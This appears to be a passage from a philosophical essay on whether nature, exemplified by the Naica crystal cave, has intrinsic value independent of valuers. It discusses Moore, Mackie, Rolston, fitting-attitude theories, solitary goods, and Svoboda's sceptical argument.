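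Benzoni accepts Callicott's view that value requires a subject and Rolston's view that value does not depend on human valuing. He tries to reconcile them by arguing that experience is everywhere. He draws on the process metaphysics of Alfred North Whitehead, in which the basic units of reality are momentary events of experience. On this view, consciousness is rare, but every true individual, down to the electron, takes in its surroundings and responds to them with a small degree of freedom. Benzoni argues that we ought to promote this creativity in general, and that everything capable of it therefore has moral worth.

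Benzoni's main argument is that the claim "entities without experience exist" is meaningless, because it is purely negative and no possible experience could verify it. He infers that its opposite, that all individuals are subjects of experience, is true. This doesn't follow, because the denial of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless. Nor is the claim purely negative, since someone who says that an electron has no experience can also say that it has mass and charge. He adds that physics may be indeterministic, and that monkeys with probes in their brains have moved objects by thought. Neither point is much evidence about whether electrons feel anything, and he admits that such findings are not conclusive.

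Even if Benzoni's theory is right, it gives little reason to think that the cave has a good of its own. In a note, he excludes rocks and oceans as aggregates rather than true individuals. The particles in the crystals might have some trivial experience, but they would presumably still have it after the crystals dissolved. The loss of the crystals would therefore not be bad for anything.

### What could make a cave valuable

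Feinberg used the Taj Mahal to argue that mere things have no value of their own. He said that its custodians may preserve it for the sake of national pride or art lovers, but not "for its own sake", because a mere thing has no welfare to protect. He concluded that its value consists entirely in being the object of other beings' interests.

The phrase "for its own sake" has two meanings. Protecting a dog for its own sake usually means protecting it for the dog's benefit. In that sense, nobody can protect the Taj Mahal or a cave for its own sake. But valuing something for its own sake can also mean valuing it as an end, and people can value a building or a cave in this way without supposing that this benefits it. Non-instrumental value requires only the second sense. Feinberg is right that a cave has no good of its own, but this doesn't show that the cave is valuable only for what it does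 for others.

Its value therefore needs another explanation. Green suggests that most things in nature are valuable because of their relation to something else, and that the health of the biosphere may be the one good that does not depend on circumstances, because life and value in general depend on it. Rivers and soils would then be valuable for what they contribute to the whole. But she points out that many people also value rock formations and the frozen deserts of Antarctica, which may contribute nothing to the health of the biosphere. She suggests instead that beautiful rock formations may be valuable as ends, but only relative to creatures who can appreciate beauty.

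An expressivist or a subjectivist can accept this easily, since people can have attitudes towards rocks as well as trees. A realist who holds that the cave was valuable before anyone found it has a harder task. Facts about flourishing looked like good candidates for values that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, but the cave does not flourish. The realist has to say that its beauty, its age or the way it formed makes it valuable, although none of these is good for the cave.

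## How moral realists explain value that depends on no valuer

The value of the cave at Naica might rest on its beauty, its age and the way it formed, but realists who try to say what the value itself is face a dilemma. If it has nothing to do with how anyone would respond to the cave, it is hard to see what it adds to the cave's size, chemistry and history, or why a person who learned of it should care. If the value is the cave's power to move people, it is clear why they care, but the value then seems to come from people.

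Elliot sharpens the first half of the dilemma by separating three claims that people often run together when they call values objective:

1. Facts that do not depend on anyone's approval, even hypothetically, make value judgements true.
2. These facts are prescriptive in themselves, meaning that they call for a response whatever anyone happens to want.
3. Anyone who grasps these facts will feel moved by them to some extent, even if she had no relevant desire beforehand.

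A realist needs only the first claim, but a theory with only that claim describes facts that need not concern anyone. Elliot thinks such a theory is mistaken because it leaves out the prescriptive side of moral judgements. A realist who also accepts the other two claims has to believe in facts that seem unlike any others.

### Moore's simple property

Moore thought that goodness is a simple property that nobody can explain in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* treats him as the standard example of a primitivist, someone who holds that there is no further account of what a good thing's goodness consists in.

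Moore's best-known argument that goodness is a non-natural property concerns attempts to define "good". Suppose someone says that "good" just means "pleasant". Whether a particular pleasure is good still seems a real question, whereas nobody needs to ask whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Moore thought the same would happen with any definition in terms of properties that psychologists or natural scientists study.

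Moore's argument shows less than he hoped, because two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. People who knew no chemistry could sensibly ask whether water is H2O, and the answer was yes. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though no definition reveals it.

If Moore is right, though, the cave's value is fully independent of valuers, but we can say almost nothing else about it. For instance, an exact copy of the cave would have to be equally valuable in Moore's sense. But if value is a further property, distinct from the structure of the crystals, it is not obvious why two caves with the same structure could not differ in value.

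### The argument from queerness

The philosopher J. L. Mackie made the classic case against such properties in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). His argument from queerness is that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, because they would have what Elliot, paraphrasing him, calls "to-be-valuedness" built into them. The fact that the Naica crystals consist of gypsum doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to protect the cave, but if the cave had objective value of this kind, everyone would have a reason to protect it, regardless of what they wanted.

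Mackie also asked what could connect such values with ordinary facts. We might say that the cave is valuable *because* its crystals grew so slowly, but no scientist has described such a relation. How people could know about objective values is a separate problem, and evolutionary explanations of what people value make it harder to solve. A simpler alternative, which McShane mentions on behalf of the critics, strengthens the argument. It holds that value enters the world through valuers, and if that explains everything people say and do about caves, a further property seems unnecessary.

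Mackie inferred that claims about objective value are all false. He therefore had to show that ordinary people make such claims, and there is some evidence that they do. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found in 2008 that people generally treat ethical statements as more objective than statements about conventions or tastes, and as slightly less objective than scientific ones. But someone can treat a value as objective without thinking that it motivates everyone who recognizes it, so a realist can drop Elliot's third claim without giving up much of what people ordinarily think.

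The second claim is that value facts give people reasons to respond, whatever those people want. Some realists defend it by arguing that Mackie's own argument depends on facts of the same kind. Terence Cuneo argued in *The Normative Web* (2007) that facts about what people ought to believe are as strange as moral facts. If a geologist has strong evidence that water has filled the mine, she has a reason to believe it, even if she doesn't want it to be true. If there could be no reasons of this kind, nobody would have a reason to accept the argument from queerness.

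An error theorist may answer that evidence only makes a belief likely to be true, and that whether people ought to believe what is likely depends on their aims. This is hard to accept, because a man who ignores clear evidence of his father's crimes seems to be making a mistake even if he would rather not know. Still, Cuneo's argument shows at most that some reasons do not depend on what people want, and caves might not give us any reasons of that kind.

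Other realists deny that values have to be objects or forces that belong in a complete physics. Ross compared the moral order with the structure that the axioms of geometry and arithmetic express. Hardly anyone doubts arithmetic because no instrument detects numbers, so the comparison makes non-natural facts seem less strange. But nobody has a proof that settles whether an unseen cave is good, as mathematicians have for their theorems. Intrinsic value is also supposed to give people a reason to protect the things that have it, and mathematical facts don't give anyone a reason to protect numbers.

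### Rolston's natural property

A realist who finds non-natural properties too strange can say that value is an ordinary part of nature. McShane remarks that Rolston's theory is very similar in structure to Moore's, the main difference being that Rolston takes value to be a natural property, like being made of carbon. In *Are Values in Nature Subjective or Objective?*, Rolston (1982) defended this view against an old argument about perception.

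Since Galileo and Locke, philosophers have distinguished primary qualities, such as shape and mass, from secondary qualities, such as colour and taste, which depend on how things affect a perceiver. In the 1930s, Samuel Alexander classed values as tertiary qualities, which a mind adds by interpreting what it perceives. We cannot see or touch value or detect it with an instrument, and we stop noticing it when we think about something else, so many people have concluded that it is not really there.

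Rolston replies that much of biology would fail the same test. No sense organ detects whether something is a seed or a moss, and its shape, mass and colour do not settle the question. Biologists have to decide using theories they may later revise, but seeds do not exist only in biologists' minds. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks value must be subjective because people have to interpret what they see. It does not show that value is objective, because interpretations can be mistaken, as when people took comets for omens.

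Rolston's positive argument is based on what living things do. Haemoglobin carries oxygen much better than myoglobin, the molecule he says it evolved from, and this helped animals survive long before anyone could appreciate it. He thinks it is arbitrary to call the improvement a mere "biofunction" and use the word "value" only once consciousness appears. The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that objects are valuable only because they can lead to good experiences. Rolston answers that the starch in a potato will feed the plant in spring if nobody digs the potato up, so a person who eats it takes over a value that was already there.

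Rolston concedes that colour is a secondary quality, yet he counts the value of a hawk's protective colouring as an objective fact. This makes the colouring's value less dependent on perceivers than the colour itself. Anyone who thinks value depends on perceivers at least as much as colour does will find this implausible. But camouflage helps a hawk if other animals fail to notice it, whatever people think of hawks. If value is just this sort of usefulness, Rolston can accept that it is more objective than colour.

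More seriously, this sort of usefulness may not be what people were arguing about. Elliot points out that if value just consists in contributing to an organism's biological goals, then saying that its struggle to survive has value is a tautology. The claim would be true and independent of valuers, but it would not close the gap O'Neill found between a thing's good and a reason to promote it.

Rolston treats objective value in nature as a hypothesis that experience can support. If nature has value, he argues, we should expect it to excite people, and it does. When part of nature leaves people unmoved, he suggests, they may have failed to register its value, or it may have none. With both explanations available, it is hard to imagine an experience that would count against the hypothesis.

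In his best example, he imagines admiring the moon over a summit through the evening mist, then discovering that he was looking at the disc of a microwave antenna. He would judge the experience false and be unable to recover it. So people do expect their appreciation to fit the facts. But the relevant fact is that the disc is an antenna, and someone who thinks that people confer value on moons and not on antennas would expect the same disappointment.

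The theory is least convincing about the crystals in the cave. They have no biological goals, so usefulness to an organism cannot explain their value, but Rolston includes them anyway. He calls a crystal a bounded individual that he might wish to protect, and he extends value to meandering rivers and chains of lakes, because "anything is of value here which has a good story to it". Chemists can find out how the crystals formed, but calling that a *good* story is itself a value judgement, so being valuable no longer looks like a natural property in the way that being made of carbon is.

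### Value as something like colour

Other moral realists accept that value is connected to valuers but argue that it is still real. David Hume compared vice and virtue to sounds, heat and cold, which he considered perceptions in the mind, not qualities in objects. According to O'Neill, John McDowell and others used the same comparison to defend the reality of value. Grass is still green when no one sees it, so if beauty is like greenness, a cave that no one sees can be beautiful.

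The colour model makes value independent of valuers in O'Neill's weak sense but not in his strong one. The cave's beauty would exist without observers, but nobody could say what it is without mentioning the delight an ideal observer would feel. Moore's and Rolston's properties, if they exist, are independent in both senses. Since an ideal observer is a hypothetical judge, the colour model is not realist by Schwenkenbecher and Rubin's definition, and it implies something close to claim (b), that value has its source in human attitudes.

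O'Neill doubts that much is at stake between Hume's followers and their opponents. Both sides can agree that unseen grass would look green to an observer, and that we cannot describe greenness without mentioning observers. They disagree about whether to call such a property "real", and nothing specific to forests or caves helps settle that question.

That seems right if value is simply a power to produce feelings, but McDowell did not think it was. In "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), he observed that a colour merely causes certain experiences, whereas a value is supposed to *merit* a response. Danger, which he also discussed, is a closer parallel. A harmless spider may frighten more climbers than a frayed rope does, but only the rope merits fear. David Wiggins, who called his view a sensible subjectivism, suggested that such properties and our responses to them develop together, with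 neither coming first. People learn what is funny by laughing at things, and they refine their sense of humour by arguing about what is funny.

Moral realists can use the idea of merit to respond to the case of people who would burn a forest for fun. Even if everyone came to enjoy such fires, the forest would not merit burning. The idea also allows human sensibility to matter without being the source of value. Someone with no sense of humour will miss a joke, and someone with no sense of beauty may miss what is good about a cave, but it does not follow that the joke is funny *because* people laugh. If this is all the model means, it supports only claim (c), that people judge from a human standpoint.

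But merit is an evaluative notion, so the same dilemma arises. If human sensibility determines what merits awe, then value has a human source. If it does not, realists need to explain what does, and facts about merit may be as strange as the objective values Mackie described.

### How it makes sense to care

The fitting-attitude analysis turns the idea of merit into a general theory of value. It holds that a thing is valuable if and only if it is fitting to value it, and that it is valuable *because* valuing it is fitting. In 1948, A. C. Ewing analysed good as "fitting object of a pro attitude" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A pro attitude is any way of favouring something.

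The fitting-attitude analysis differs from both subjectivism and Moore's view. A subjectivist might say that a person is admirable if anyone who knew the facts and reflected on them would admire her, whereas a fitting-attitude theorist says that she is admirable if she deserves admiration, whether or not anyone would admire her.

T. M. Scanlon's version, which revived interest in the analysis in 1998, helps answer Mackie's question about what connects value with ordinary facts. On his "buck-passing" account, the size and slow growth of the crystals give people a reason to protect the cave. To call the cave valuable is to say that it has features that give people such reasons, and its value is not a further property that gives them one. Realists who accept this still believe in facts about reasons, but they no longer need a separate, unexplained property of goodness. If Cuneo is right, anyone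 who thinks people should believe what the evidence supports needs facts about reasons anyway.

Realists can accept the analysis if facts about which attitudes are fitting do not depend on anyone's attitudes. The analysis becomes a form of subjectivism if those facts depend entirely on human psychology.

Some philosophers think the analysis gets the order of explanation wrong, because it seems fitting to value a thing *because* it is valuable. Orsi and Garcia (2021) make the objection more precise in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*. Whether an attitude fits its object depends partly on what the attitude is like. Awe may fit a chamber of giant crystals partly because awe is a response to greatness, but the nature of awe does not seem to help make the chamber valuable. A defender can answer that the size of the crystals makes the chamber valuable, while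 the nature of awe helps explain why size should matter. This answer is more convincing as an account of the value of being awesome, which obviously has to do with awe, than of the value of simply being good.

McShane uses the analysis to explain claims about intrinsic value, which she takes to be claims about how it makes sense to care about something. Love, respect, reverence and awe all involve valuing a thing in its own right. If a man tells a woman that he values her only because she reminds him of someone else, she will doubt that he loves her. On McShane's account, a thing has intrinsic value if it merits at least one such attitude.

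Her example of getting this wrong is Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, who valued money for its own sake and people for their usefulness. He valued each in the wrong way, so changing how much he valued them would not have corrected his mistake. Different attitudes also call for different treatment. It makes sense to keep the Mona Lisa in a case so that it changes as little as possible, but it would be terrible to treat a daughter that way. Someone in awe of the Naica crystals might want to leave the cave underwater, even though nobody could then see them.

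An attitude can "make sense" for reasons that do not show its object is valuable. McShane imagines an employee whose boss fires people who do not admire her and is very good at detecting pretence. If the employee cannot find another job, it makes sense to admire the boss, but this does not make her admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reasons problem, and it is why McShane says more precisely that a valuable thing must *merit* the attitude. Likewise, if awe at wild places is good for people's health, they have a reason to cultivate it, but this does not show that wild places merit awe.

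McShane does not specify which features merit awe, though she acknowledges that a complete theory would have to. Answering that a thing merits awe because it is awesome would be circular. So her account explains what two people disagree about when one loves a canyon and the other thinks that love is a mistake, but it does not establish which of them is right.

She also leaves open whether anything has value in a world without valuers. One could say no, because nothing can merit treatment from beings that do not exist, or yes, because any valuers who came along would have reason to value it. The second answer works for an undiscovered cave but fails when a valuer's arrival would destroy the thing that was good.

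### The problem of solitary goods

Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, based an objection to the fitting-attitude analysis on such cases. Orsi sets out the argument in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*. A world with happy egrets but nobody who could favour anything seems to be a good state of affairs. Yet nobody inside that world can favour it, because if someone did, the world would contain a favourer. Bykvist varies the example to suit the different attitudes that "favouring" might mean.

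| Attitude | Good state | Why the attitude cannot be fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally bringing the state about | Happy egrets but no past, present or future agents | Whoever brought it about would be an agent |
| Pursuing it, or being disposed to choose it | The same | It cannot be fitting to pursue what nobody could bring about |
| Taking pleasure in it, where this requires the state to be real | Happy egrets but no one who takes pleasure in anything | The pleasure would prevent the state from being real |
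| Taking pleasure in it, where this requires only believing it to be real | Happy egrets but no past, present or future believers | The belief would be false just because somebody held it |

If the states are good but the attitudes cannot be fitting, then being good is not the same as being fitting to favour in any of these ways.

The example assumes that creatures can be happy without favouring anything. But if a bat values her pup, a happy egret presumably likes its food, so it may count as a favourer too. Even so, the analysis here requires an attitude to the state of the whole world, which an egret does not have. Moore's beautiful world poses the same problem without any animals, for anyone who agrees that it is good.

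The main reply is that people can favour the egrets' world from another one. Readers of the example may do this when they feel pleased at the thought of the egrets, although they know that the egrets' world is not their own. Bykvist allows that emotions people feel when they daydream or read fiction might escape this argument. Orsi explains why they do. To believe something is to believe that it is actually so, and it is irrational to hold a belief that could not be true in any world where someone held it. But a person can contemplate something without supposing that it is actual. Such pleasure can therefore be fitting even though no possible world contains both the pleasure and its object. As with the rigidified definition, we judge another world from ours, but by what merits a response rather than by what we happen to approve of.

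Orsi treats an example of Jonathan Dancy's in the same way. Someone with no friends or relatives dies suddenly, far from any help, and nobody is in a position to grieve. If other people had known, they would have had reason to grieve, but then the death would not have been solitary in the relevant sense. A reader, though, can be sorry about the death without being part of the scenario.

These replies are easy to accept because we are the ones doing the contemplating. Hurtig (2019) asks defenders of the analysis to explain how anyone could counterfactually favour something that is actually good. The difficulty is clearest if the egrets' world is the actual one. Anyone who could fittingly favour it would then be merely possible, and it is unclear how such a person could have that particular world in mind, rather than just egrets of that general sort. If the world's value depends only on its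 general features, a full description may be enough for them to favour it. Hurtig does not present this as a conclusive argument, and it seems fair to treat it as a demand for an explanation.

Contemplation also raises what Bykvist calls the distance problem. It should be fitting to favour the better of two things more. But it seems fitting for a mother to be more pleased by her own child's pleasure than by another child's equal pleasure, and for people to be more upset by a recent tragedy with a few victims than by the Punic Wars. It also seems fitting to be more upset by 100 deaths that happened yesterday than by 101 that only could have happened. Solitary goods are always distant in this last way, because anyone who contemplates them must live in a different world.

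One solution is to measure value by the response that would be fitting if the distance were removed:

x is good to degree n if and only if it would be fitting to favour x to degree n if one contemplated x at zero distance.

A person might be at zero distance if she stood behind a veil of ignorance and did not know who she was, what time it was or which world was actual. Bykvist objects that nobody can be this ignorant about a solitary state. Anyone who contemplates a world with *unhappy* egrets and no contemplators can tell that it is not actual, so nobody can contemplate it at zero distance. Many logicians count a conditional as true if its "if" clause is impossible. On that view, the definition absurdly implies that the world of unhappy egrets is good.

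Orsi replies that the veil only requires a person to treat what she knows as irrelevant, not to forget it, just as a juror can disregard evidence she was not supposed to hear. The person can then contemplate the unhappy egrets at zero distance, and it is fitting for her to be displeased.

But we need to know which facts the contemplator should disregard. A mother should ignore the fact that a child is hers but not that the child is in pain, and the obvious explanation is that only the pain affects how bad the situation is. If we decide that way, the account is circular, because we use facts about value to work out which attitudes are fitting, and fitting attitudes were supposed to explain value. The Routleys had a similar problem when they let a forest's value determine which possible valuer was relevant. Orsi could avoid the circularity by saying in advance that the veil covers only the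 contemplator's own relation to what she contemplates, which fits all his examples. He admits that he needs to do more work on which facts to veil.

Moore could say that the egrets' world is good without mentioning attitudes, but he could not explain why its goodness should matter to anyone. Realists can address this by adopting the fitting-attitude analysis, which defines a good thing as one that it is fitting to care about. They then have to make sense of attitudes across possible worlds.

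### Realism without value in nature

Even if a realist solved all these problems, a cave or a forest might still have no value of its own, as Ross believed. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but that figure does not show how many of them think an unseen cave is good.

Each of these theories is compatible with a view like Ross's. A follower of Moore can say that only conscious states have the non-natural property. A naturalist can identify value with pleasure instead of biological function. A fitting-attitude theorist can say that it is fitting to favour the experience of seeing the crystals, but that awe at crystals nobody will ever see is misplaced, like fear of a harmless spider. Solitary goods do not settle the matter either. Bykvist's example is persuasive because the egrets are happy. If we replace them with crystals, only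 people who already think unseen crystals are good will see a counterexample.

Elliot mentions a more surprising possibility, that someone could believe in objective, non-natural value and also hold that it exists only where valuers approve of something. It would then be an objective fact that nothing matters unless somebody cares about it, so the cave would have been worthless if nobody had ever cared about it.

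## Whether we can know of any values besides human ones

Even if the cave at Naica has value that depends on nobody, people may have no way of finding this out. Critics who make claim (d), that human values are the only ones we can know to be real, do not have to deny that there are others. Their reasoning might go like this:

1. We know that a value is real only where we know of a being that holds it and acts on it.
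2. Humans are the only such beings we know of.
3. So human values are the only values we know to be real.

This sounds like ordinary caution. We know that people care about justice because some of them go to prison for it, but we have no similar evidence that a canyon cares about its own preservation.

### Values people hold and what things are worth

The first premise relies on two meanings of "value". A woman who says that her values include honesty and fresh air is describing her attitudes, but if she wonders whether fresh air is worth moving house for, she is asking about its worth.

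If values are attitudes, premise 1 is hard to deny. An attitude has to belong to someone, and behaviour is usually good evidence of it. But then the conclusion is just that we know of no beings besides humans that care about things. This has no bearing on whether the cave is valuable, because nobody claimed that the cave cares about anything.

If "value" means worth, the argument reaches the conclusion critics want, but premise 1 is no longer supported, because people can act on a value that has no worth. Duellists sometimes died for their code of honour. Their deaths are strong evidence that they cared about honour, but they don't show that an insult was worth dying over. If acting on a value proved its worth, slaveholders and abolitionists would both have proved the worth of their conflicting values.

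A critic could close the gap by saying that having worth just means being valued by someone. But this is claim (b), so the argument would assume that moral realism is false and could not be a reason to reject it. This definition would also let fish and caves have worth. Pister valued the Devil's Hole pupfish for its own sake and defended it all the way to the US Supreme Court, so by this definition its value is as real as any other.

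Premise 2 has a separate problem. Our evidence that bats care about things is of the same kind as our evidence that other people do, namely behaviour and a similar nervous system. A critic could insist on the kind of certainty Rolston expresses when he adapts Descartes: "I cannot doubt that I value." But by that standard, each of us could know only of our own values. If the critic relaxes the standard enough to include other people, many other species meet it too. The critic needs a standard that all humans meet and no other species does, and it is hard to think of one that isn't arbitrary.

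### Two worlds that look the same

Svoboda (2011), in *Why there is no Evidence for the Intrinsic Value of Non-humans*, gives a better sceptical argument, which does not depend on who holds which values. It applies only to the kind of value that Rolston attributes to nature, which a thing has regardless of its relations to other things and of what any actual or possible valuer thinks. Svoboda leaves open whether nature has value in some other sense, such as the conferred value that Callicott defends.

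Svoboda imagines two natural worlds, A and B, that are alike in every respect except that some non-human things in A have intrinsic value and nothing non-human in B has it. An investigator called Hubert explores both worlds for as long as he likes. He cannot tell from anything he observes that the things in A are valuable. If he inferred that a tree in A was valuable from its observable properties, he would have to say the same of its twin in B, and he would be wrong about the twin. Svoboda thinks we are no better placed than Hubert, because we cannot tell which kind of world we live in.

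His argument, slightly condensed, is this:

1. People are justified in believing that some non-human natural things have mind-independent intrinsic value only if they have evidence for it.
2. The evidence would have to come from a faculty of intuition or from an inference from observable properties.
3. Humans have no such faculty.
4. The inference fails, because the same observable properties could just as well exist in a world without this value.
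5. So people have no evidence that non-human things have it.
6. So people are not justified in believing that they do.

Premise 4 is the crucial one, and its phrase "just as well" can mean two things. It may mean only that the observable properties do not guarantee the value, but evidence rarely guarantees what it supports. Smoke is evidence of fire because it is much more common where there is a fire, even though we can imagine smoke without one. To show that our observations are no evidence at all, Svoboda needs the stronger claim that we would be equally likely to make them whether or not the value existed.

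Probability theory makes the difference precise. Let H be the hypothesis that some non-human things have objective value, and let E be everything we observe about them. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The expression in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H. Suppose I think there is a 10% chance of a fire next door, or odds of 1 to 9. If smoke is nine times as likely with a fire as without one, seeing smoke makes the odds even, and I should think the chance is 50%. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change. Whether someone starts out 10% or 90% confident that forests have objective value, they should be exactly as confident after a lifetime of studying them.

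So even if Svoboda is right about the evidence, it does not follow that forests probably lack objective value. A sceptic who thinks the probability is low needs another reason, perhaps that a world without the extra property is simpler. That reason is part of the argument from queerness and does not depend on the comparison between the two worlds.

Imagining world B shows at most that P(E | not-H) is above zero, just as imagining smoke without fire shows that smoke does not prove there is a fire. To show that the ratio is 1, Svoboda needs a reason to think that value makes no difference to anything we observe.

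### Whether world B is possible

Defenders of objective value can object that A and B could not both exist. Moore wrote in 1942 that if a thing is good, its goodness follows from some of its natural properties, though other things may be good because of different properties. Two things with exactly the same natural properties must therefore be equally good. This principle, called supervenience, implies that the forests in B are valuable if their duplicates in A are.

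Svoboda replies that the possibility he has in mind is logical, not physical or metaphysical. We can conceive of the two worlds without contradicting ourselves, because value is a distinct property that no set of observable properties logically implies. He thinks logical possibility is enough for his argument.

The logical possibility of an undetectable alternative does not seem to be enough to remove our evidence. If it were, we would have no evidence of the past or of other minds. Without contradiction, a world that looks exactly like ours could have begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, or other people could behave as they do and feel nothing. Svoboda could reply that the past helps to explain the fossils, whereas value does not help to explain anything about a forest. That may be a good reply, but it depends on what value explains, not on what is logically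 possible.

It is also doubtful that the two worlds are free of contradiction. In *Postmodernism, Value and Objectivity*, Attfield (2001) defines the intrinsically valuable as what there is reason to desire, cherish or foster in virtue of its own nature, and he thinks whatever has such value has it by conceptual necessity. On this definition, if the nature of a tree in A gives people a reason to cherish it, an exact duplicate must give them the same reason. Anyone who denied this would seem not to understand what "in virtue of its own nature" means.

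However, supervenience does not tell us which things are valuable. It implies that exact duplicates are alike in value, and this is equally true if neither has any. The sceptic can therefore give up the two worlds and ask which of two principles is correct:

P1: Crystals that grew slowly to an enormous size give people a reason to preserve them.

P2: They give people no such reason.

Whichever of P1 and P2 is correct may be correct in every possible world. But this doesn't help us find out which one is correct, just as knowing that an unproved conjecture in arithmetic could not have been false if it is true doesn't help us find out whether it is true. The crystals look the same whether P1 or P2 is correct, so looking at them gives no evidence for one over the other. Moore's reply therefore succeeds against Svoboda's example, but it replaces a doubt about the cave with a doubt about a general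 principle that covers caves.

Only reflection could help us choose between P1 and P2, which takes us back to premise 3. Svoboda says that anyone who appeals to intuition must show that humans have such a faculty, that it can perceive mind-independent value, and that it is reliable. Green lists the implausibility of such a faculty among the standard arguments against Moore. These are fair criticisms of a sixth sense for value. But someone who considers P1, compares it with cases she is surer about and looks for inconsistencies is reasoning rather than perceiving, as Svoboda himself does when he judges that A and B involve no contradiction. Such reasoning may be less reliable when the subject is value, since Moore and Ross reflected carefully on unseen beauty and disagreed. Reflection therefore gives us some evidence about caves, though it is weak.

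### The same doubt about human worth

Suppose that Hubert visits two more worlds, C and D, whose inhabitants are exactly alike except that only the people in C have objective worth. In both worlds, people love their children, fear death and think highly of themselves. If Hubert interviewed everyone, he would hear the same answers in C as in D. So if premise 4 is right about trees, it is also right about people.

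The parity problem is that anyone who uses Svoboda's argument to dismiss the value of forests must also give up the evidence for objective human worth. Svoboda seems willing to accept this. His title mentions only non-humans, but his introduction says that people have no good reason to believe that *anything* has mind-independent intrinsic value. His position is consistent, but his argument cannot support claim (d), which requires human values to be better known than others.

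*On the Critique of "The Environmental Ethics Project"* argues that other criticisms of environmental ethics have the same weakness. For example, if the notion of intrinsic value is untenable, that is a problem for any view on which there are moral reasons to do anything. A related paper by Samuelsson, *A Counterfactual Argument for Environmentalists to Endorse Non-Instrumental Value in Nature*, maintains that on most accounts of non-instrumental value, nature's having it is not particularly mysterious. Even if the criticisms apply equally to human value, this does not show that forests are valuable, because an error theorist can agree and conclude that neither forests nor people have any value.

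Newman relies on the burden of proof instead. He cites Svoboda among the sceptics and reminds ecologists of Hitchens' razor, the maxim that we may dismiss without evidence any claim made without evidence. Yet he says it is widely accepted that sentient beings, at least, plausibly have intrinsic value. Wide acceptance is a weak argument, and if it were a strong one, conservationists could appeal to opinion polls. Newman could cite the grounds philosophers have offered for the value of sentient beings, such as their interests and their capacity for experience. But the claim that interests make a being objectively valuable is the same type of principle as P1, and nobody has observed that it is true.

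Pain offers the best hope of breaking the parity. When I burn my hand, the badness of the pain seems to be part of how it feels, not something I conclude from a neutral sensation. A sceptic can answer that I notice only how much I want the pain to stop, and can describe a world where people hate the same pain but it isn't objectively bad. But I find it much harder to believe that such a world is possible than to believe that an unvisited cave is worthless.

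If people know first-hand that pain is bad, they know at least one value better than they could know the value of a cave. But pain does not seem to be bad only when humans feel it. Someone who accepts that dogs feel pain has the same reason to think that dogs' pain is bad. So this reply supports something like Ross's view, on which only conscious states are good or bad in themselves, rather than claim (d).

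### Arguments that start from our own value

In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, Callicott tries to use our confidence in our own value to argue for the value of the pupfish. He reports that people kept asking Pister what good the fish was, including colleagues in a department that mostly provided anglers with game fish. When Pister spoke of ethics, one of them said "you lose me". Pister eventually found it better to ask "What good are you?" in reply.

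The question is meant to show that people hope to be useful to their families and friends, but do not think they would lose their claim to live if they turned out to be useless. They therefore believe they have some value beyond their usefulness. Callicott calls this the phenomenological proof that intrinsic value exists. He says we experience intrinsic value, like consciousness, "introspectively and irrefutably".

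But people only experience valuing themselves. A man in a deep depression may sincerely say that he is no good. We think he is mistaken, but he has introspected as carefully as anyone, so introspection can't be how we know that he has worth. Callicott says later in the paper that the remaining value may not belong to a person's constitution the way a central nervous system does. The argument therefore does not establish objective value, even for humans.

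Pister's question works better as a demand for consistency. Someone who rejects usefulness as the measure of his own worth cannot simply assume that it measures a fish's worth. He may be able to explain the difference, perhaps by saying that he cares whether he lives and a species does not. But then he is discussing which things can matter for their own sakes rather than what the pupfish is for, and this is the discussion Pister wanted people to have. Michigan Tech's *Conserving for Nature's Sake or Our Own?* describes conservation researchers who put his question to critics with doubts about species such as the dusky seaside sparrow.

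Rolston's "I cannot doubt that I value" has a similar limit. I can be certain that I value something and wrong about whether it is worth valuing, just as Descartes could be certain that he was thinking without being certain that what he thought was true. Rolston does not claim otherwise. He uses the remark to explain how people wrongly conclude that there is no value outside their minds. They take their valuing selves wherever they go, so they find those selves present in every case. He answers that the scales on which people measure value do not create it, any more than scientific scales create what scientists measure. This is right about measurement in general, but scientists can check one instrument against another, and it is less clear what would count as checking a valuation.

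The Routleys argue that a series of means has to end in something valuable as an end. This regress argument seems more promising because it does not begin with anyone's feelings. Callicott calls it the teleological proof of intrinsic value and traces its form to Aristotle.

"Instrumental value" has the same two meanings as "value". If it means that people want a thing as a means, the argument shows only that they must want something as an end, which is a fact about their attitudes. If it means that a thing really is worth having as a means, the conclusion is about worth, but an error theorist will reject the premise, which is also about worth. Attfield thinks the premise would be hard to reject in practice, since anyone who still tries to do anything is committed at least to the instrumental value of breathing. An error theorist could answer that breathing keeps her alive and that she wants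 to live, without claiming that her life is worth anything.

The philosophers Monroe Beardsley and Anthony Weston objected that the argument has the same faults as the argument for a First Cause. Perhaps the series of means could go on for ever. Suppose that V(n) means that the nth thing in an endless series is valuable, and that each thing gets its value from the next:

V(n) if and only if V(n + 1), for every n.

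This is consistent whether everything in the series is valuable or nothing is. Attfield's argument therefore also has to assume that derived value must come from something that has value of its own. That is reasonable. If everyone in an endless queue has only the ten pounds he borrowed from the person behind him, we still want to know where the money came from.

Attfield also considers whether values could support one another in a circle, as the words in a dictionary define each other. He answers that a dictionary is useful only to readers who already understand some of the words. So he seems entitled to conclude that if anything is worth having as a means, something is worth having as an end. This does not settle, as he says, whether that value is objective or where it is located, so pleasure might be the only thing worth having as an end.

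Callicott thinks Rolston extends the regress argument to plants, whose thorns and nectar are useful to them and so must serve some end. But this shows at most that a plant's survival is an end *for the plant*, which leaves open the question O'Neill raised about greenfly.

### How anyone could learn what is valuable

A realist might answer the sceptics by saying that people discover value in nature. Svoboda quotes a 1996 review of Rolston's *Conserving Natural Value* in which Norton wrote that Rolston should at least explain how people can do this. Norton thought that Rolston's theory required access to a world outside human experience and would collapse into scepticism without it. Drawing on the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Wilfrid Sellars, he argued that even if value is an observable property, perception and language shape whatever people know about it.

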